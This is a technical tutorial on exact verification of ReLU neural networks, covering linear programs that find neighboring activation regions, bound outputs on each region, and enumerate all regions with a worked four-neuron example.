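x1 + x2 = 1/2·(2·x1 − 1) + 1/2·(2·x2 − 1/2) + 3/4.

The two brackets are the functions of neurons 3 and 4, which are at least 0 on the region, so x1 + x2 is at least 3/4. As with Farkas certificates, a solver finds the multipliers (here 1/2 and 1/2) while it solves the LP.

Whether a neuron can be flipped depends on the input set. If the box only allowed x1 ≥ 0.6, the minimum for neuron 3 would be 0.2 instead of −1/2. Neuron 3's edge at x1 = 1/2 would lie outside the box, so the neuron could not be flipped. Some edges of a region may come from the box rather than from a neuron, like the edge at x1 = 1. An input that crosses such an edge leaves the input set.

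We can also write the flip LP with a variable for every neuron. For neuron 2, we remove the constraint z2 ≥ 0 and minimize z2, but keep the equation h2 = z2 even where z2 is negative. The real network would output h2 = 0 there, but modeling this would bring back the nonlinearity. We don't need to model it because only the behavior at the facet matters, and z2 = 0 there, so h2 = 0 either way.

For the same reason, the point q that the solver returns need not lie in the neighboring region. In the region of 1011, neuron 2's function is −x1 + x2, and the flip LP has a minimum of −1 at (1, 0). The neighbor across neuron 2's facet is the region of 1111, but (1, 0) has the pattern 1110. The LP's formula for neuron 4 gives 1/2 there, while the real preactivation is −1/2. To find a point in the neighboring region, a program has to take a small step from r across the facet.

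### Dropping, relaxing or reversing the inequality

Published algorithms use three variants of this test.

Vincent and Schwager drop the inequality and solve the LP above. They write constraints as a·x ≤ b and maximize a·x, which is the same program with the signs changed.

Gaines and Bi keep the inequality but relax it by 1. In the notation used here, they minimize g_i subject to g_i ≥ −1 and the other constraints, and neuron i is flippable if the minimum is below 0. For 1111 the minima become 3/4, −1/2, −1/2 and −1, so only the value for neuron 4 changes. The relaxation gives the same answer because g_i can go at least slightly below 0 if its inequality defines a facet, and any negative value is enough.

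Relaxing the constraint helps when the input set is unbounded. Without the box, neuron 4's original program has no minimum, because 2·x2 − 1/2 decreases forever as x1 goes to infinity and x2 to minus infinity together. A solver would report "unbounded", which also means that the neuron is flippable, but the code has to handle a third outcome. With the relaxed constraint, the minimum is always at least −1. Gaines and Bi give a different reason for relaxing the constraint: to reduce errors from limited numerical precision.

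Gaines and Bi take the idea from Komei Fukuda, a specialist in computation with polyhedra. Fukuda's FAQ entry *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities from a system* covers how to decide whether one inequality in a system follows from the others. The signs in Gaines and Bi's paper are inconsistent as printed, so anyone who implements the test should check them. The paper defines the region by inequalities of the form "≤ 0", but its objective pushes x away from the inequality that it has just relaxed.

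Xu and colleagues replace the inequality g_i ≥ 0 with g_i ≤ 0, keep the other constraints, and solve the feasibility LP. If the LP is infeasible, the original inequality is redundant.

The three variants agree on all four neurons of 1111, but they can disagree when the minimum of the flip LP is exactly 0. For example, suppose we add a fifth neuron to the first layer, with z5 = x1 + x2 − 3/4, and no later neuron uses its output. Its switching surface touches the region of 1111 only at the corner (1/2, 1/4). Another example is a fifth neuron that is a copy of neuron 2.

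| Inequality tested | Drop | Relax by 1 | Reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neuron 1 | 3/4, no | 3/4, no | empty, no |
| neuron 2 | −1/2, yes | −1/2, yes | a triangle, yes |
| x1 + x2 − 3/4 ≥ 0 | 0, no | 0, no | one point, yes |
| neuron 2, with a copy present | 0, no | 0, no | an edge, yes |

In the corner case, dropping and relaxing give the right answer, but reversing does not, because the constraints are closed (they use ≤ and ≥) and the corner satisfies both g_i ≥ 0 and g_i ≤ 0. Xu and colleagues define a surface as a boundary of the region whenever the reversed system is feasible, so the fifth neuron's surface would count as a boundary even though the "neighboring region" on the other side would be a single point. Contact of this kind is likely in the Lyapunov networks of the previous section. To exclude it, we can require g_i ≤ −ε for a small ε, or use the largest-ball program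 to check that the reversed system has an interior.

The duplicate case is worse for the tests that drop or relax an inequality. Neuron 2 and its copy impose the same inequality, so if we drop either one, the other still enforces it. The minimum is then 0, and the dropped inequality looks redundant. A program that tests each inequality against the full list and then deletes every one that looks redundant would delete both, and the computed region would extend past a true edge.

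Vincent and Schwager warn that removing duplicates first is critical. They divide each inequality by the length of a_i, which makes positive multiples of the same inequality identical, and keep only the copy with the lowest index. The test of that copy then gives −1/2, as it should. Their pseudocode also deletes redundant inequalities one at a time, so in exact arithmetic one copy would survive even if duplicates were not removed first.

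Reversing the inequality has the opposite problem. Xu and colleagues note in their appendix that their test doesn't identify identical inequalities as redundant, so it marks both neuron 2 and its copy as boundaries. If we flip only one of them, the new pattern requires x1 − x2 to be both ≥ 0 and ≤ 0, and its region is just the edge where x1 = x2. A search that accepts this flat region can then flip the other neuron and reach the real neighbor, but it will have counted extra regions on the way.

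### Later neurons get new formulas

Once we know that neuron 2 is flippable in the region of 1111, we want the neighbor's inequalities. In a network with one hidden layer, we would reverse neuron 2's inequality and be done. Here, as we saw earlier, neurons 3 and 4 get new formulas too:

| Neuron | Inequality in 1111 | Inequality in 1011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 |
| 2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | −x1 + x2 ≥ 0 |
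| 3 | 2·x1 − 1 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0 |
| 4 | 2·x2 − 1/2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 − 1/2 ≥ 0 |

The change follows a simple rule. With the other neurons' states fixed, the preactivation of a later neuron j depends on h_i linearly:

z_j = (terms that don't involve neuron i) + c·h_i.

The number c is the total effect of all active paths from neuron i to neuron j. Since h_i equals z_i while neuron i is on and 0 when it is off, switching it off subtracts c·z_i from z_j. For neuron 3, c is 1, so z_3 becomes 2·x1 − 1 − (x1 − x2) = x1 + x2 − 1. For neuron 4, c is −1, so z_4 becomes 2·x2 − 1/2 + (x1 − x2) = x1 + x2 − 1/2.

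The same rule applies to the output, where c is 2 and the formula 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1/2 becomes the constant −1/2 that we found earlier for 1011.

On the facet, z_i is 0, so the old and new formulas agree, as continuity requires. At (0.6875, 0.6875), for example, both versions of z3 give 0.375. Away from the facet the formulas differ, so the system with one reversed inequality describes a different set from the neighboring region. If we reverse only neuron 2's inequality, we get the triangle with corners (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1). The region of 1011 is the triangle with corners (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which has twice the area. The two triangles share the edge along x1 = x2, which is enough to test whether the neuron can be flipped. To continue from the neighbor, we need its true inequalities.

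The set of flippable neurons also changes. Neuron 4 is flippable in 1111 but not in 1011, where neuron 3's inequality x1 + x2 ≥ 1 implies neuron 4's inequality x1 + x2 ≥ 1/2.

These changes of formula also explain why switching surfaces in deeper layers are not flat. Neuron 3 switches where h1 + h2 = 1. Where neurons 1 and 2 are both on, this is the vertical line x1 = 1/2. The line meets neuron 2's surface at (1/2, 1/2) and turns to follow x1 + x2 = 1, and it meets neuron 1's surface at (1/2, −1/2) and turns to follow x1 − x2 = 1. Hinz and van de Geer (2021), in *Deep ReLU Programming*, use a network that matches neurons 1, 2 and 3 of the running example, apart from the order of the first two, and describe this surface as a line with two kinks. Together with the surfaces of neurons 1 and 2, it cuts the plane into seven regions.

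Gaines and Bi call such a surface by its usual name, a bent hyperplane, and note that it can intersect itself or come in separate pieces. In the one-input network above, neuron 3's surface consists of the two points −1/2 and 1/2. But within a single region of the earlier layers, the surface is always flat, so a linear program can test it.

### Neurons that switch together

So far, each crossing has changed the state of one neuron, but a crossing can change several at once, even when no neuron is an exact copy of another. If we remove the biases from the running example, then z3 = h1 + h2 and z4 = h1 − h2. In the region where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, h2 is 0, so z1, z3 and z4 all equal x1 + x2 and the pattern is 1011. When an input crosses the line x1 + x2 = 0, all three neurons switch off at once and the pattern becomes 0000.

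| Neuron | Inequality in 1011 | Inequality in 0000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −x1 − x2 ≥ 0 |
| 2 | −x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −x1 + x2 ≥ 0 |
| 3 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |
| 4 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |

All three neurons' surfaces contain the facet, so all three are flippable by the definition above, but none can flip alone. The flip LP tests whether a neuron can flip alone, so it returns 0 for each of the three unless we remove the duplicates first.

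Vincent and Schwager prove a theorem that covers these cases. Suppose that two regions share a facet, and let g ≥ 0 be the first region's inequality on that facet. For every hidden neuron j:

- If g_j is neither a positive multiple of g nor zero everywhere in the first region, neuron j has the same state in both regions.
- If g_j is a positive multiple of g or zero everywhere, then in the second region neuron j's inequality is a positive multiple of −g ≥ 0 or reads 0 ≥ 0, and we choose its state to make this true.

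(With their scaled inequalities, Vincent and Schwager write the multiple as a factor α that is 0 or 1. As printed, the first case applies if neuron j's inequality differs from α times the facet's "for some" α. Every neuron meets that condition, so it has to mean "for both values of α".)

The proof uses continuity. In the first case, g_j is positive at points inside the facet and stays positive a short distance beyond it, so neuron j doesn't switch. In the second case, z_j is 0 on the whole facet. The two regions' formulas for z_j must agree on the facet, so the second region's formula is also 0 there. A linear formula that is 0 on a piece of a flat surface is a multiple of that surface's formula. For example, in the plane, a formula that is 0 at two points of the line x1 + x2 = 0 must be a multiple of x1 + x2. The second region lies on the side where g is negative, so neuron j's inequality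 there must be a multiple of −g ≥ 0 or the trivial 0 ≥ 0.

To find the neighbor's pattern, we flip the first neuron on the facet and then go through the later layers in order, because each neuron's new formula depends on the states of neurons in earlier layers. Only neurons in the second case need to be checked.

Crossing back from 0000 to 1011 shows why we have to include neurons whose function is zero everywhere. In 0000, neurons 3 and 4 have no switching surface, and the flip LP for neuron 1 returns −2, which would normally mean that neuron 1 can flip alone. But after neuron 1 turns on, z3 and z4 become x1 + x2, which is positive in the new region, so both neurons must turn on too. If z4 were −h1 − h2, it would become −x1 − x2, and neuron 4 would stay off. The argument that a neuron with a negative minimum flips alone assumed an interior point where every g_j is positive, and no such point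 exists if some g_j is always 0.

In the direction from 1011 to 0000, the inequalities allow either state for neurons 3 and 4, since 0 ≥ 0 holds in both cases. Both neurons are recorded as inactive because, by convention, a preactivation of 0 counts as inactive. A program that flips only neuron 1 would record the pattern 0011, which no input has. The inequalities for 0011 describe the correct triangle and its formula gives the correct output, but the program may reach the same triangle from elsewhere, record it as 0000 or 0010, and so count it more than once.

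Copies can also lead to formulas that never apply. In another of Hinz and van de Geer's examples, two first-layer neurons both compute the single input x, and a second-layer neuron computes h1 − h2, which is 0 for every input. If we treat only the second copy as on, which the closed inequalities allow at x = 0, the difference becomes −x, and the second-layer neuron seems to have a switching surface at 0.

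Networks with independent random biases almost never have these problems. Hinz and van de Geer prove that if the biases are independent given the weights, and no bias takes any particular value with positive probability, the network is "regular" with probability 1. In a regular network, the coefficient vectors of the neurons that switch at the same point are always linearly independent. Two neurons on the same facet would have parallel vectors, so regularity rules them out. It also rules out three surfaces meeting at one point of the plane, and therefore the corner contact that makes the reversed test give a wrong answer. Regularity does not rule out coincidences between a neuron's surface and a side of the box.

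Gaines and Bi make a similar assumption, under which each facet belongs to exactly one neuron. The assumption fails only for a set of weights of measure zero.

The theorem doesn't cover every trained network. A network without biases violates its condition, as in the example above, and so does one whose biases are rounded to a few possible values. Training also doesn't draw biases independently at random. Some evidence on trained networks comes from Plate and colleagues, who enumerated regions by switching one neuron at each facet, using a convex hull algorithm instead of linear programs to find the facets. They assumed that no two neurons switch together and noted that a violation would be detectable, because the program would enter a region with an empty interior. They never observed one. For code that has to work on any network, Vincent and Schwager's rule is safer than assuming that neurons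 switch one at a time, and it adds little computation because it needs no further linear programs.

### Comparing neighbors one layer at a time

Xu and colleagues avoid the recalculation by building up the regions layer by layer and never comparing regions across an earlier layer's surface. In the running example, the first layer cuts the box along its two diagonals into four triangles, which they would call level-1 regions. The second layer then cuts these triangles into the ten regions of the full network.

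In their terms, two regions are neighbors at a given level only if they have the same pattern in all earlier layers and differ in one entry of the current layer. The two regions then have the same formulas and differ only in the direction of one inequality. Reversing that inequality therefore describes the neighbor exactly, without checking whether later neurons also switch.

The regions of 1111, 1110, 1101 and 1100 all lie in the level-1 triangle where neurons 1 and 2 are on, and flipping neuron 3 or 4 moves between them. To flip neuron 2, the algorithm returns to the first level, moves from this triangle to the next one, finds a point in it and restarts the second layer from there. It never establishes that 1111 and 1011 share an edge. Xu and colleagues show the same situation in their own example network, where a single crossing separates two regions. They do not count the two as adjacent,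 because they belong to different level-1 regions.

A neuron can be flippable at one level but not in the full network, because the two tests use different constraints. At level 1, the flip LP for neuron 1 minimizes x1 + x2 subject only to x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and the box. The minimum is −2, at (−1, −1), so neuron 1 is flippable in the triangle, although it isn't flippable in the region of 1111 inside it. The triangle borders neuron 1's surface along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0, but inside the triangle only the regions of 1110 and 1100 touch this diagonal.

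Both approaches can reach every region. Working one layer at a time is enough to check each region in turn. To find which regions border each other, as Gaines and Bi do for their graph, we need the facets on the surfaces of all layers, and we have to update the later neurons' formulas whenever we cross a facet.

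## Finding the smallest and largest output on a region

On a region, the output is linear in the input, so y = Cx + d, where C has one coefficient per input and d is a constant. We find C and d by applying the recursion for Ak and dk once more, to the output layer. For 1111 this gives the formula we already know, y = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1/2, so C = (2, −2) and d = −1/2.

### The output LP

To find the range of y on the region, we solve this program twice, once for each direction:

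- minimize (then maximize) Cx + d
- subject to g_i(x) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron i, and x in the input set

This is the output LP. If we keep a variable for every neuron, we don't need C and d, because the objective is h3 − h4.

The output LP, unlike the flip LP, has to keep every neuron's inequality, because the formula for y holds only on the region. Without neuron 4's inequality, the maximum for 1111 would be 7/2, at (1, −1), where the network actually outputs 1.

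With all the inequalities in place, the values at the region's four corners are:

| Corner | y |
| --- | --- |
| (1/2, 1/4) | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 |
| (1, 1) | −1/2 |
| (1, 1/4) | 1 |

The maximum is 1, at (1, 1/4). The minimum is −1/2, and the whole edge from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1) attains it, because x1 = x2 there.

### Why checking the corners is enough

If x is in a bounded region but isn't a corner, some line through x stays in the region for a short distance both ways. y changes at a constant rate along this line, so at least one of the two directions doesn't make y worse. We move that way until we reach the boundary of another of the region's inequalities, then repeat while staying on that boundary. Each move leaves at least one fewer dimension to move in, so we reach a corner after at most as many moves as there are inputs. For example, to maximize y from (0.8, 0.5), where y is 0.1,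 we can increase x1 until we reach the side of the box at (1, 0.5), where y is 0.5. Then we move down that side to the corner (1, 1/4), where y is 1.

Points other than corners can also be optimal, as they are on the edge where y = −1/2. The simplex method returns one of the edge's two ends, while an interior-point method may return a point between them. Code that uses the location of the optimum, and not only its value, shouldn't rely on the solver returning a particular optimal point.

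If the region is unbounded, a move may never reach a boundary. Without the box, x1 can grow forever in the region of 1111 and y grows with it, so the solver correctly reports "unbounded" for the maximum. The minimum is still −1/2, so the output can have a finite minimum or maximum even on an unbounded region.

### Why interval arithmetic gives looser bounds

Interval arithmetic bounds y with less computation by letting each number take any value in its own interval, independently of the others. The smallest box around the region of 1111 has x1 between 1/2 and 1 and x2 between 1/4 and 1. Over this box, the smallest y is 2·(1/2) − 2·1 − 1/2 = −3/2, and the largest is 2·1 − 2·(1/4) − 1/2 = 1.

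The value −3/2 requires the input (1/2, 1), which isn't in the region because neuron 2 is on only if x1 exceeds x2. Interval arithmetic leaves out this constraint between the two inputs, which the output LP includes.

More links disappear if we propagate intervals through the layers, as verifiers usually do, instead of first working out the formula for y. Starting from the same box, h3 lies between 0 and 7/4 and h4 between 0 and 3/2, so the upper bound on y rises as well:

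| Method | Bounds on y |
| --- | --- |
| intervals, layer by layer | −3/2 to 7/4 |
| intervals, using the formula for y | −3/2 to 1 |
| output LP | −1/2 to 1 |

In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for preferring linear programs when bounding the neurons of a whole network: interval arithmetic is simple but ignores dependencies between neurons. Both methods give valid bounds, so there is no need to solve an LP if the looser interval bound already answers the question.

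### What the multipliers show

The identity

y = −1/2 + 2·(x1 − x2)

proves that y is at least −1/2 on the region, because the bracket is neuron 2's function and can't be negative there. For the maximum, we have

y = 1 − 2·(1 − x1) − 1·(2·x2 − 1/2).

The first bracket comes from the side of the box and the second from neuron 4. Neither can be negative, so y is at most 1.

Such a proof always exists if the LP has an optimum. For a minimum, we look for multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 and a number m with

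Cx + d = m + Σ λ_i·g_i(x) for all x,

where the sum includes the inequalities of the input set. Any such choice proves y ≥ m. Finding the multipliers with the largest m is itself a linear program, known as the dual, and the largest m equals the true minimum of y (strong duality). Interval arithmetic also fits this form. Its bound of −3/2 comes from

y = −3/2 + 1·(2·x1 − 1) + 2·(1 − x2),

a correct proof of a weaker bound. It uses neuron 3 and the top of the box, and the dual finds that using neuron 2 is better.

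At an optimum, every term λ_i·g_i(x) is zero (complementary slackness), so an inequality with a positive multiplier holds with equality. We can therefore use the positive multipliers to identify which inequalities determine the bound. Neuron 2's inequality alone determines the minimum, while neuron 4's inequality and the limit x1 ≤ 1 determine the maximum.

Each multiplier is also the rate at which the maximum changes as its limit changes. The limit x1 ≤ 1 has the multiplier 2, so tightening it to x1 ≤ 0.9 lowers the maximum by 0.2, to 0.8. Economists call this rate a shadow price. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) uses these rates to decide which side of an input box to cut in half when a bound is too loose. Its bounds come from a relaxation of the network over the box, not from a single region, but the multipliers have the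 same meaning. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) similarly uses a dual to estimate which neuron is best to split on.

These rates can mislead in two ways. First, a neuron's multiplier applies only to the region's formula, so it doesn't predict what happens in the next region. Neuron 4's multiplier is 1, so relaxing its inequality to 2·x2 − 1/2 ≥ −0.1 would raise the LP's maximum by 0.1. The network's maximum output wouldn't rise, because neuron 4 turns off beyond its own surface and y becomes 2·x1 − 1, which is still at most 1. Second, inequalities can tie. If neuron 4 had an exact copy, the solver could give either one the multiplier 1, but relaxing only one of them wouldn't change the LP's maximum.

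### Checking a threshold

To prove that y stays above some threshold, we can minimize y and compare the minimum with the threshold. We could also add "y is below the threshold" to the constraints and test feasibility, but linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, so we would need a small gap ε. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has an example in which the number to check is 1/2 − p − q, where p and q are each known to be at most 1/4. The paper sets ε to 1/12 and adds the constraint 1/2 − p − q ≤ −1/12. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1/12, so the system is infeasible, which rules out values of −1/12 or less. The bounds on p and q alone give 1/2 − p − q ≥ 0, which rules out every negative value, so here bounding the number proves more than the feasibility test and needs no ε.

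If the outputs have to satisfy several inequalities, we need one output LP for each inequality, since breaking any one is a violation. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* does this on every region. If an output is bad only when it satisfies all of several inequalities, we add them all to the region's constraints and solve one feasibility LP.

### Classifiers

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. On a region all the scores are linear, so the difference between any two is also linear. To check that the classifier predicts class c everywhere on a region, we minimize (score of c) − (score of r) for each rival class r. For a classifier of handwritten digits, this takes nine LPs. If all nine minima are positive, the prediction is c on the whole region. If one is negative, the rival scores higher than c at the input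 where the minimum is reached.

To compare the scores of two classes, the LP should have their difference as its objective, rather than bounding each score separately. Suppose h3 and h4 are the two scores, so that y = h3 − h4. On the region of 1111, h3 ranges from 0 to 1 and h4 from 0 to 3/2. These ranges imply only that y is at least −3/2, while the output LP gives −1/2. The bound from the ranges is looser because the extremes of h3 and h4 occur at different inputs.

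Xu and colleagues tested a digit classifier with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons on 50 images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.05, many of the counterexamples were in the same region as the original image, where this set of LPs finds them immediately. For some other images, the search went through more than 10,000 regions before finding a counterexample.

### The nearest input of another class

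We may also want to know how little an input has to change before the prediction changes. Let p be the original input, with y > 0, and let the other class be y ≤ 0. If we measure change by the largest change in any one input (the L∞ norm), the program on one region is:

- minimize t
- subject to −t ≤ x_j − p_j ≤ t for every input j, Cx + d ≤ 0, and x in the region

For the sum of the changes (the L1 norm), we use a separate t_j for each input and minimize their sum. Both are linear programs. The straight-line distance (the L2 norm) gives a quadratic program with a convex objective and linear constraints, so a local optimum is still a global one.

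In the running example, the point p = (0.8, 0.5) has x1 − x2 = 0.3. For y ≤ 0 we need x1 − x2 ≤ 1/4, so the difference must shrink by at least 0.05.

| Norm | Program | Distance | A nearest point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ | linear | 0.025 | (0.775, 0.525) |
| L1 | linear | 0.05 | (0.75, 0.5) |
| L2 | quadratic | about 0.035 | (0.775, 0.525) |

All inputs within these distances of p are in the region of 1111, so no other region can contain a closer counterexample. If a distance reached past the region's boundary, we would also have to check other regions. If the program is infeasible, the region has no counterexample.

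With several rival classes, there are two ways to set this up. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, solve one program per rival and require only that the rival's score is at least that of the original class. Xu and colleagues require the rival to beat every other class as well. The smallest distance over all rivals is the same, because whenever the original class loses, some class has the highest score. The first version has fewer constraints. The second also gives the nearest input of each particular class, which is useful if we want to know how to get a specific decision. (For two classes, Xu and colleagues' constraint as printed changes the sign of the score but not of the decision threshold, so it is correct in both directions only if the threshold is 0.)

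In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) use linear and quadratic programs like these to compute the distance from an input to the facets of each region. They work outward from the input until the closest remaining facet is on the decision boundary.

### Probabilities instead of scores

Many two-class classifiers have one output y and convert it into a probability with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The sigmoid increases with y, so the probability is smallest and largest at the same inputs as y. On the region of 1111, y ranges from −1/2 to 1 and the probability from about 0.38 to 0.73.

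With more classes, the usual function is softmax, which gives class q the probability

1 / (1 + S), where S = Σ e^(score of i − score of q), summed over the other classes i.

The exponents are linear on a region, so S is a convex function of the input. To make class q as likely as possible, we minimize S, which is a convex problem. An attacker who wants class q to be as unlikely as possible has to maximize S. Convexity doesn't guarantee finding the maximum, because a convex function can have several local maxima on a region, and a solver that climbs from its starting point can stop at one that isn't the largest. Xu and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the convexity of S guarantees the optimum of the attacker's problem.

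For instance, a region might have a single input x between −1 and 1, where class q has score 0 and its two rivals have scores 3x and −2x. Then S = e^(3x) + e^(−2x).

| | S | Probability of q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = −1 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| x = 1 | 20.2 | 0.05 |

Both ends are local maxima, so a solver that starts left of about −0.08 climbs to x = −1 and misses the global maximum.

A convex function on a bounded region still has its maximum at a corner, so comparing all the corners is guaranteed to find it. This is easy with two inputs, but a box of 784 pixels alone has 2^784 corners. Reusing the score-difference LPs takes less computation. Here the largest differences are 3 and 2, so S can't exceed e^3 + e^2, or about 27.5, and the probability of q is at least 0.035. This bound is valid but lower than the true minimum of 0.047. If we only want to know whether the predicted class can change,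 we can ignore softmax, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

### Searching from region to region

Some users want a good input rather than a proof. An engineer might train a network to imitate a chemical process and then look for the settings with the highest predicted yield. Exact solvers can handle only fairly small networks of this kind, according to Plate, Ganzer and colleagues. Solving the output LP on only some of the regions and keeping the best result takes less computation.

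Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, draw random inputs, find each one's activation pattern and solve the LP for its region. With enough samples this finds the best region with probability 1, but it may take a long time to sample a point in a small region. For example, a random point in the box has a 1 in 128 chance of landing in the region of 1101.

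Their second algorithm starts from the corner the LP finds. Some neurons have a preactivation of 0 there, and the algorithm lets these take either state while fixing all the others. This gives a small mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) that covers every region touching the corner. The algorithm repeats this step from each better point until it finds no further improvement.

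Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, use only linear programs:

1. Solve the output LP on the region of the current input.
2. If the output improved, continue past the optimum in the same direction, by 1% of the distance just covered, and move any coordinate that leaves the input set back inside.
3. Repeat from the new input, and stop when an LP brings no improvement.

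In the running example, the search starts at (0.8, 0.5), and the first LP leads to (1, 1/4), where y = 1. The extra step leads to (1, 0.2475), in the region of 1110. The maximum there is also 1, so the search stops. In this example, 1 is also the largest output in the whole box.

From (−0.2, 0.1), however, the search ends immediately. That input is in the region of 0000, where y is 0 everywhere, so the LP can't improve on it. The mixed-integer version can't improve on it either, because y is also 0 in every region it can reach from there. The LP search reaches 1 from only about a quarter of the starting points in the box.

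The search can get stuck because the network's output isn't a concave function of the input, even though each piece is linear. The LP finds the best point within a region, but the search compares only neighboring regions and never accepts a lower output to reach a higher one later. The LP version may stop before it reaches a local optimum, because it tries only one of the regions beyond the corner. Four regions meet at (1/2, 1/2) in the running example, and Croce and Hein note that with many inputs the number of regions around such a point grows roughly exponentially. The length of the extra step also matters, because a long step can jump over a small region and a very short one may not leave the old region in floating-point arithmetic.

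Hinz and van de Geer modify the simplex method so that it can switch to an adjacent region at each corner it visits. On a regular network whose regions have corners, their algorithm ends at a local minimum or detects that the output is unbounded below.

Tong, Cai and Serra compared their LP search with the mixed-integer version and with Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, giving each method an hour on networks with random weights and up to three layers of 500 neurons. The LP search found a value at least 1% better than the mixed-integer search in 64% of cases and at least 1% worse in 12%. Against Gurobi, the figures were 55% and 12%. The LP search did better mainly because it is faster. On networks with 100 inputs and two layers of 500 neurons, it reached 25 final solutions on average, while the mixed-integer search reached one.

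They also maximized a score difference near each of 50 digit images, this time on a trained classifier. The LP search did better than Gurobi on 68% of the images and worse on 30%. On 10% of the images, it found a counterexample when Gurobi did not.

For larger networks, solving even one LP per step becomes slow. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, replace the LP with a gradient step, which takes about as much computation as running the network. When progress stalls, their search restarts near the best input found so far. They tested networks with random weights, up to 1,000 inputs and up to eight layers of as many as 10,000 neurons. The gradient search did better overall, but the LP search did better on the smallest networks and narrowed the gap somewhat when given more time. The gradient search also had to be tuned for each network size by first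 trying 45 combinations of settings on five networks.

In verification, these searches can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. Croce and Hein compared such a search with the true optimum on two small digit classifiers. Their method starts from a counterexample found by another attack, samples points around the best ones found so far, and solves the nearest-counterexample program on each point's region, for at most 1,531 regions per image. It found the nearest counterexample for all 50 test images on both networks. The widely used Carlini–Wagner attack found changes that were on average 3% and 7% larger than necessary for the two networks, and about 45% larger in the worst case. Croce and Hein knew their own answers were optimal only because they had also solved each problem with an exact mixed-integer program.

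## Visiting all the regions of an input set

The output LP and the flip LP together make an exact verifier. The first checks a property on one region, and the second finds the neighboring regions where it still has to be checked. To verify a bound on the output, such as y ≤ 1.2, we keep a queue of activation patterns and proceed as follows:

1. Choose an input in the input set, run the network on it and put its pattern in the queue.
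2. Take the first pattern from the queue and write out its region's inequalities.
3. Solve the output LP on the region. If the optimum breaks the bound, stop and return the input where it does.
4. Run the flip LP for every neuron. For each flippable neuron, work out the neighbor's pattern and add it to the queue, unless it has been there before.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the queue is empty, stop, because the property holds.

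This is breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph. The nodes are the regions, and two regions are linked if they share a facet.

This search doesn't need the feasibility LP, because the first pattern comes from an actual input and a region on the other side of a facet can't be empty. The starting input should lie inside its region, not on a boundary, as Vincent and Schwager note. It's enough to check that no preactivation is 0 at that input.

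Once the program has checked a region, it can discard the inequalities and keep only the pattern. With 300 neurons, a pattern takes 300 bits, so a million patterns fit in about 40 megabytes.

### The search on the running example

We start from (0.8, 0.5) again and test the neurons in numerical order. The last column lists the patterns we add to the queue from each region, with the flipped neuron in brackets.

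| Visit | Region | Output y | Range of y | New neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1111 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1/2 | −1/2 to 1 | 1011 (2), 1101 (3), 1110 (4) |
| 2 | 1011 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1001 (3) |
| 3 | 1101 | 1/2 − 2·x2 | −1/2 to 0 | 1100 (4) |
| 4 | 1110 | 2·x1 − 1 | 0 to 1 | 0110 (1) |
| 5 | 1001 | 1/2 − x1 − x2 | −1/2 to 0 | 1000 (4) |
| 6 | 1100 | 0 | 0 | 0100 (1) |
| 7 | 0110 | x1 − x2 − 1 | 0 to 1 | none |
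| 8 | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0000 (1) |
| 9 | 0100 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | none |

The queue is empty after ten regions. The smallest value in the table is −1/2 and the largest is 1, so the output range over the whole box is [−1/2, 1], which proves y ≤ 1.2.

The property y ≥ −1/4 fails on the first region. The output LP there has a minimum of −1/2, which the network reaches at, for example, (1/2, 1/2). We can confirm the violation by running the network on this input, and the search doesn't need to visit the other nine regions. If the search starts from (−0.2, 0.1) in the region of 0000 instead, it finds a violation in the fifth region it visits.

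The full search makes 40 flip tests, four per region. The neuron is flippable in 28 of them, but only nine of these lead to a new pattern. The other 19 lead to patterns the search had already added to the queue, partly because it tests each shared edge from both sides.

### Why the search misses no region

Suppose the search starts in one region, and another region also has an interior inside the input set. Let p be a point inside the first region and q a point inside the second. The input set is convex, so it contains the straight segment from p to q. If the segment always passes from one region to the next through a facet, the search will find each region along the segment from the one before it, including the one that contains q.

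The segment could also pass through a corner, where regions can touch without sharing a facet. For example, the segment from (0.8, 0.5) to (−0.8, −0.5) goes through the origin, where it passes from the region of 1100 to the region of 0000, which isn't a neighbor. We can avoid the corner by moving q slightly, to (−0.8, −0.4). The segment then passes just above the origin and crosses the region of 1000, so the full route is 1111, 1101, 1100, 1000, 0000.

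Moving q always works. In the plane, there are finitely many corners, so only finitely many directions from p lead to one, while q can move anywhere in a small disc. With more inputs, we have to avoid all faces that have at least two dimensions fewer than the input space. The lines from p through such a face form a set with at least one dimension fewer than the space, so they cannot fill a ball around q.

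The argument also depends on each facet having only one region on its other side, because the search crosses each facet only once. The rule for neighboring patterns guarantees this, since the neighbor's pattern depends only on the region and the facet. Jordan and colleagues prove more generally that the regions form a polyhedral complex, meaning that they fit together face to face. This remains true after we intersect them with a polytope of allowed inputs.

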